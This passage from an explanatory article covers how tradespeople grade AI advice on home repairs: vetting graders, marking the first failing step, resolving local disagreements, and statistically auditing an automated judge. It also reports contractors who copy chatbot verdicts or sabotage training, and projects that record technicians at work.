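| Missing step or warning | Lay rater with a practitioner's rubric | Practitioner who writes down the essential steps before reading the answer |
| Wrong judgement of feel, sound or look | Practitioner, for a sample of answers | Two practitioners and, where it is safe, a trial piece |

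Advice on painting a shed would mostly belong in the middle column, and advice on waterproofing a shower in the last one.

The weakness of this scheme is that someone has to choose the grader before anyone has found the mistake. The question about the Queensland extension cord looks like a simple request for instructions, so a model that sorts questions could easily send it to a lay rater. Practitioners should therefore also receive a random sample from every route, including the cheapest ones.

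### Testing practitioners before they grade

A licence or a long career is a useful first filter. Akyürek and colleagues checked résumés and then made their experts pass an assessment. The assessment matters more for trades, because De Silva and colleagues' nine practitioners had relevant jobs and still did poorly on questions about alarms. Recruiters may also hire people for one skill and use them for another. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist who took a job reviewing AI-generated videos said he felt he wasn't using his journalism skills at all.

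The best test for a grader is a sample of the work, which is finding mistakes in written advice. Mazzariello (2026), in *Construction must preserve trades knowledge to know when AI is wrong*, describes this skill from his own experience as a union carpenter. A younger worker sees nothing wrong with a drawing on a tablet, but an experienced one looks at the drawing, then at the wall, and says it isn't going to work. Mazzariello thinks the experienced worker is usually right. A grader sees only the written advice, so even an experienced worker would need to show that he can find mistakes without seeing the job.

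A developer could give each candidate reviewer 20 answers, ten sound and ten with a known practical error. Suppose a plumber flags at least eight of the bad answers and no more than two of the good ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would do that well about three times in a thousand. The errors should come from failed jobs, trials or manufacturers' documents, because a test based on other plumbers' opinions would mostly reward agreement with them. Candidates should also explain each flag, to show that they found the actual error.

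The sample should match the trade and the kind of judgement, so a waterproofing contractor would need separate results for installing membranes and for choosing ones that last.

### Correcting answers and marking the first step that fails

A developer can see from a low score that a practitioner disliked an answer, but not what to change. Practitioners can give more information by also correcting the answer and marking the first step that would fail.

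Suppose a homeowner wants to hang a heavy bookshelf on a plasterboard wall, and a chatbot gives these steps.

1. Mark the height of the brackets with a spirit level.
2. Drill the holes.
3. Push in ordinary plastic wall plugs.
4. Screw the brackets to the wall.
5. Put the shelf on the brackets and load it.

A carpenter marks step 3 as the mistake, because ordinary plugs grip brick but pull out of plasterboard. Steps 4 and 5 would be fine if the brackets had something solid to hold them. If the carpenter had only given the answer a score, a developer might blame step 5, where the shelf comes down. The carpenter then changes steps 2 and 3 so that the screws go into the timber studs behind the board, and leaves the other steps unchanged.

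The developer can use the two versions as a training pair. Unlike the answers in an ordinary comparison, the versions differ only in how the shelf is fixed to the wall, so the reward model has to score the fixing. It could still learn a crude rule, such as always preferring an answer that mentions studs. Adding pairs about solid brick walls, which have no studs, would discourage that.

A missing warning isn't part of any step, so the practitioner should mark the point where the reader needed it. In the guide to oiling a table, that point is when the reader puts down the first oily rag.

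### Second opinions and local practice

A second practitioner should then check the correction. On Stagecraft, an industry expert and another reviewer at Handshake examine each contribution before OpenAI does, according to Business Insider. In Akyürek and colleagues' project, a second expert edited the work and sent comments to its writer. In both cases, as in the repair benchmark, the reviewer could see the first expert's work from the start. The second carpenter would do better to mark the chatbot's original answer alone, then compare marks with the first. That takes longer, so a developer might do it only for dangerous jobs and a sample of the others.

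Practitioners sometimes disagree without anyone being wrong. A plumber in Minneapolis avoids running water pipes through outside walls because they may freeze, while one in Miami has less reason to. Within one city, some plumbers solder copper pipe and others use press fittings. If a developer averages their grades of AI advice, both methods look mediocre.

When two practitioners disagree, the developer can first give both the same location, building and budget. If they now agree, the missing detail belongs in the question or in a rubric that applies only to those conditions. If they still disagree, the developer can ask each whether an apprentice could safely follow the other's method. If both say yes, the rubric should accept either method. If one says the other's method will fail, the developer should keep both opinions and the reasons for them on record until a trial or a reliable document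 settles the matter.

Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to hint at the relevant jurisdiction when they wrote a question, partly to make the criteria less subjective. Including the hint also separates two failures. A model may get the rule wrong even though the question indicates that the customer lives in Queensland, or it may assume somewhere else because the question gives no location.

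The developer should publish who made these decisions. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers 45 questions for anyone who reports results from an automated judge, including how they chose and validated the criteria, what the criteria miss, and the background of the people who set up the judge. The paper cites work in which people familiar with gang-related activity disagreed strongly with people who weren't about how to label data on it. A report on plumbing advice could state how many plumbers wrote the rubric and where they had worked.

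### Auditing an automated judge

Even with careful routing, an automated judge will grade most answers without human review. Practitioners can estimate how many errors the judge misses by reviewing a random sample of those answers.

Suppose a judge flags 5 percent of 10,000 answers. Practitioners review 300 of the answers, chosen at random, and find errors in 10 percent. The judge had flagged 5 percent of those same 300. For each answer, let f be 1 if the judge flagged it and 0 if not, and let y be 1 if a practitioner found an error and 0 if not. The estimated error rate is

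(mean of f over all 10,000) + (mean of y − f over the 300).

That gives 5 + (10 − 5), or 10 percent. The first term comes from the judge's verdicts on the full set, and the second corrects for the judge's average error in the sample. If the judge had flagged only 4 percent of the 300, the estimate would be 5 + (10 − 4), or 11 percent. It would be higher because the judge would have flagged a slightly smaller share of the sample than of the full set.

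The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the practitioners disagree. Suppose the judge has a recall of 30 percent and raises two false flags per 100 answers, like the first judge in the earlier 100-answer example. In every 100 answers, y − f is then 1 for the seven errors it misses, −1 for the two false flags and 0 for the other 91. If V stands for variance, N for all the answers and n for those in the sample, the 95 percent margin is

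1.96 × √(V(y − f)/n + V(f)/N).

Here V(y − f) is 0.09 − 0.05², or 0.0875, and V(f) is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The margin is about 3.4 percentage points. The practitioners' 300 verdicts alone also give a margin of about 3.4 points, so the judge's 10,000 automated verdicts barely reduce it.

The second judge in that example caught nine errors in ten but raised eight false flags per 100 answers. It finds far more errors than the first judge, but its margin is also 3.4 points because its verdicts also differ from the practitioners' on nine answers in 100. Multiplying f by a weight below 1 in both parts of the estimate makes better use of a judge like this. The table gives the margins with and without the best weight, which is about 0.5 for the first two judges.

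| Judge | Recall | False flags per 100 answers | Margin | Margin with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 3.4 | |
| First judge | 30% | 2 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Second judge | 90% | 8 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| A more accurate judge | 90% | 1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The last judge roughly halves the margin. Without a judge, practitioners would have to review about 1,200 answers to do the same.

The sample has to be random. If practitioners checked only the 500 answers that the first judge flagged, they would confirm about 300 errors and dismiss 200 false alarms, but they would never see the roughly 700 errors among the answers it passed. The audit also counts only the errors that practitioners notice. If they catch 80 percent of errors, an estimate of 10 percent means a true rate of about 12.5 percent, and the margin of error doesn't include that uncertainty.

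### Graders who ask a model

An audit doesn't capture a practitioner's judgment if the practitioner pastes the answer into a chatbot and reports its verdict. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. One said companies dismissed people "all the time" for using AI to do the work. Another had used AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches. Neither the contractors' impressions nor Mercor's statement shows how common the practice is.

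Copied verdicts can distort an audit even when they are a minority. Suppose the grader secretly copies the first judge's verdict in 30 percent of the 300 reviews. Those reviews report errors in 5 percent of answers instead of 10, so the overall estimated error rate falls to 8.5 percent. The judge's measured recall also rises from 30 to 42 percent, because it appears to catch every error in the copied reviews. The margin of error would not reveal the problem.

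Catching these graders is difficult. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of someone's work rather than use AI detection software, which it describes as unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast results. The rules also forbid reviewers from using grammar and translation tools. A developer that applied this ban to tradespeople might lose good electricians who dislike writing or work in a second language.

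Recorded speech would suit many practitioners better than writing. An electrician could read an answer, talk through its problems, and then answer a follow-up question from another electrician. Developers could also slip in answers containing errors that practitioners have found and models reliably miss. A grader who accepts most of these answers is either careless or relying on a model, and either way the developer should stop using that person's grades.

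A fourth contractor told Cox that they either chose at random or picked the worst output to sabotage the training. Hidden test answers would also catch this if a grader did it often enough.

### Pay and the fear of replacement

Poor working conditions make careless grading more likely. In a survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers who received an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for work, and only 30 percent said they were paid when no tasks were available. A plumber with customers waiting is unlikely to accept those terms, so developers may not get the plumbers they want.

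Contractors may also go unpaid for finished work. Some told Business Insider that Handshake had withheld up to several thousand dollars after accusing them of breaking its rules, and one received an email saying they could not appeal. Handshake declined to comment on the pay disputes. Dismissing graders for using AI is reasonable, but reviewers who judge AI use by writing style will sometimes accuse the wrong person. A developer could instead pay for time worked, even when it discards suspect grades, and let an independent practitioner hear appeals.

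Many graders also expect people to lose jobs because of their work. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 52 percent thought they were training AI to replace other workers and 36 percent thought it would replace them. A Stagecraft contractor told Business Insider that everyone knew they "were basically training AI to replace us". A chatbot threatens a tiler's job less than an accountant's, because a homeowner with perfect instructions still has to lay the tiles. But tradespeople could lose small repair jobs if better advice helps homeowners learn to do them themselves.

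A developer can be honest with practitioners about how their work will be used by asking permission for each use separately. An electrician might gladly help find dangerous wiring advice but refuse to let the company train a model on her corrections. The developer could respect that choice by using her grades only to evaluate a model, but would then have to keep the evaluation data separate from the training data.

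### Recording the work itself

Developers can also record tradespeople at work instead of asking them to judge text. In October 2026 HUMXN (2026), a company that sells training data, announced that it would pay the full cost of some plumbing, electrical, heating, cooling and cleaning appointments in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami. Technicians wear equipment that records the job from their point of view. HUMXN wants to sell the recordings to companies that build robots and other AI systems.

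According to HUMXN, a recording can capture what a technician examines and tests, which tools they choose and how they decide that a job is finished. This could reveal steps that practitioners leave out of their explanations, such as checking an air filter before connecting a gauge. Recordings from different cities would also cover different climates, buildings and equipment. But HUMXN's announcement describes a plan, and gives no evidence yet that a model trained on the recordings gives better advice.

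Recordings of competent work rarely show what happens when someone follows bad advice. A model could be trained on recordings of many plumbers tightening fittings correctly without learning how a beginner cracks one. Practitioners who grade the model's answers can point out that mistake and explain what it would do. They can also grade advice about jobs too dangerous to stage. Neither recordings nor grades show whether a repair lasted unless someone goes back to check.

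Consent is more complicated for recording than for grading. HUMXN says it pays the service companies but, in its announcement, doesn't mention extra pay for the technicians who wear the equipment. A technician whose employer joins the scheme may find it hard to refuse, and so may a homeowner who can't otherwise afford the repair. Other people in the house may also be recorded without agreeing to it.

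The two methods work best together. A homeowner's first message about a cold radiator and a recording of what the technician found give the developer a realistic question and a good idea of the right answer. The developer can send the message to a chatbot and ask a second technician, who hasn't seen the recording, to grade the reply. Comparing that grade with what the first technician found would test both the chatbot and the grader.
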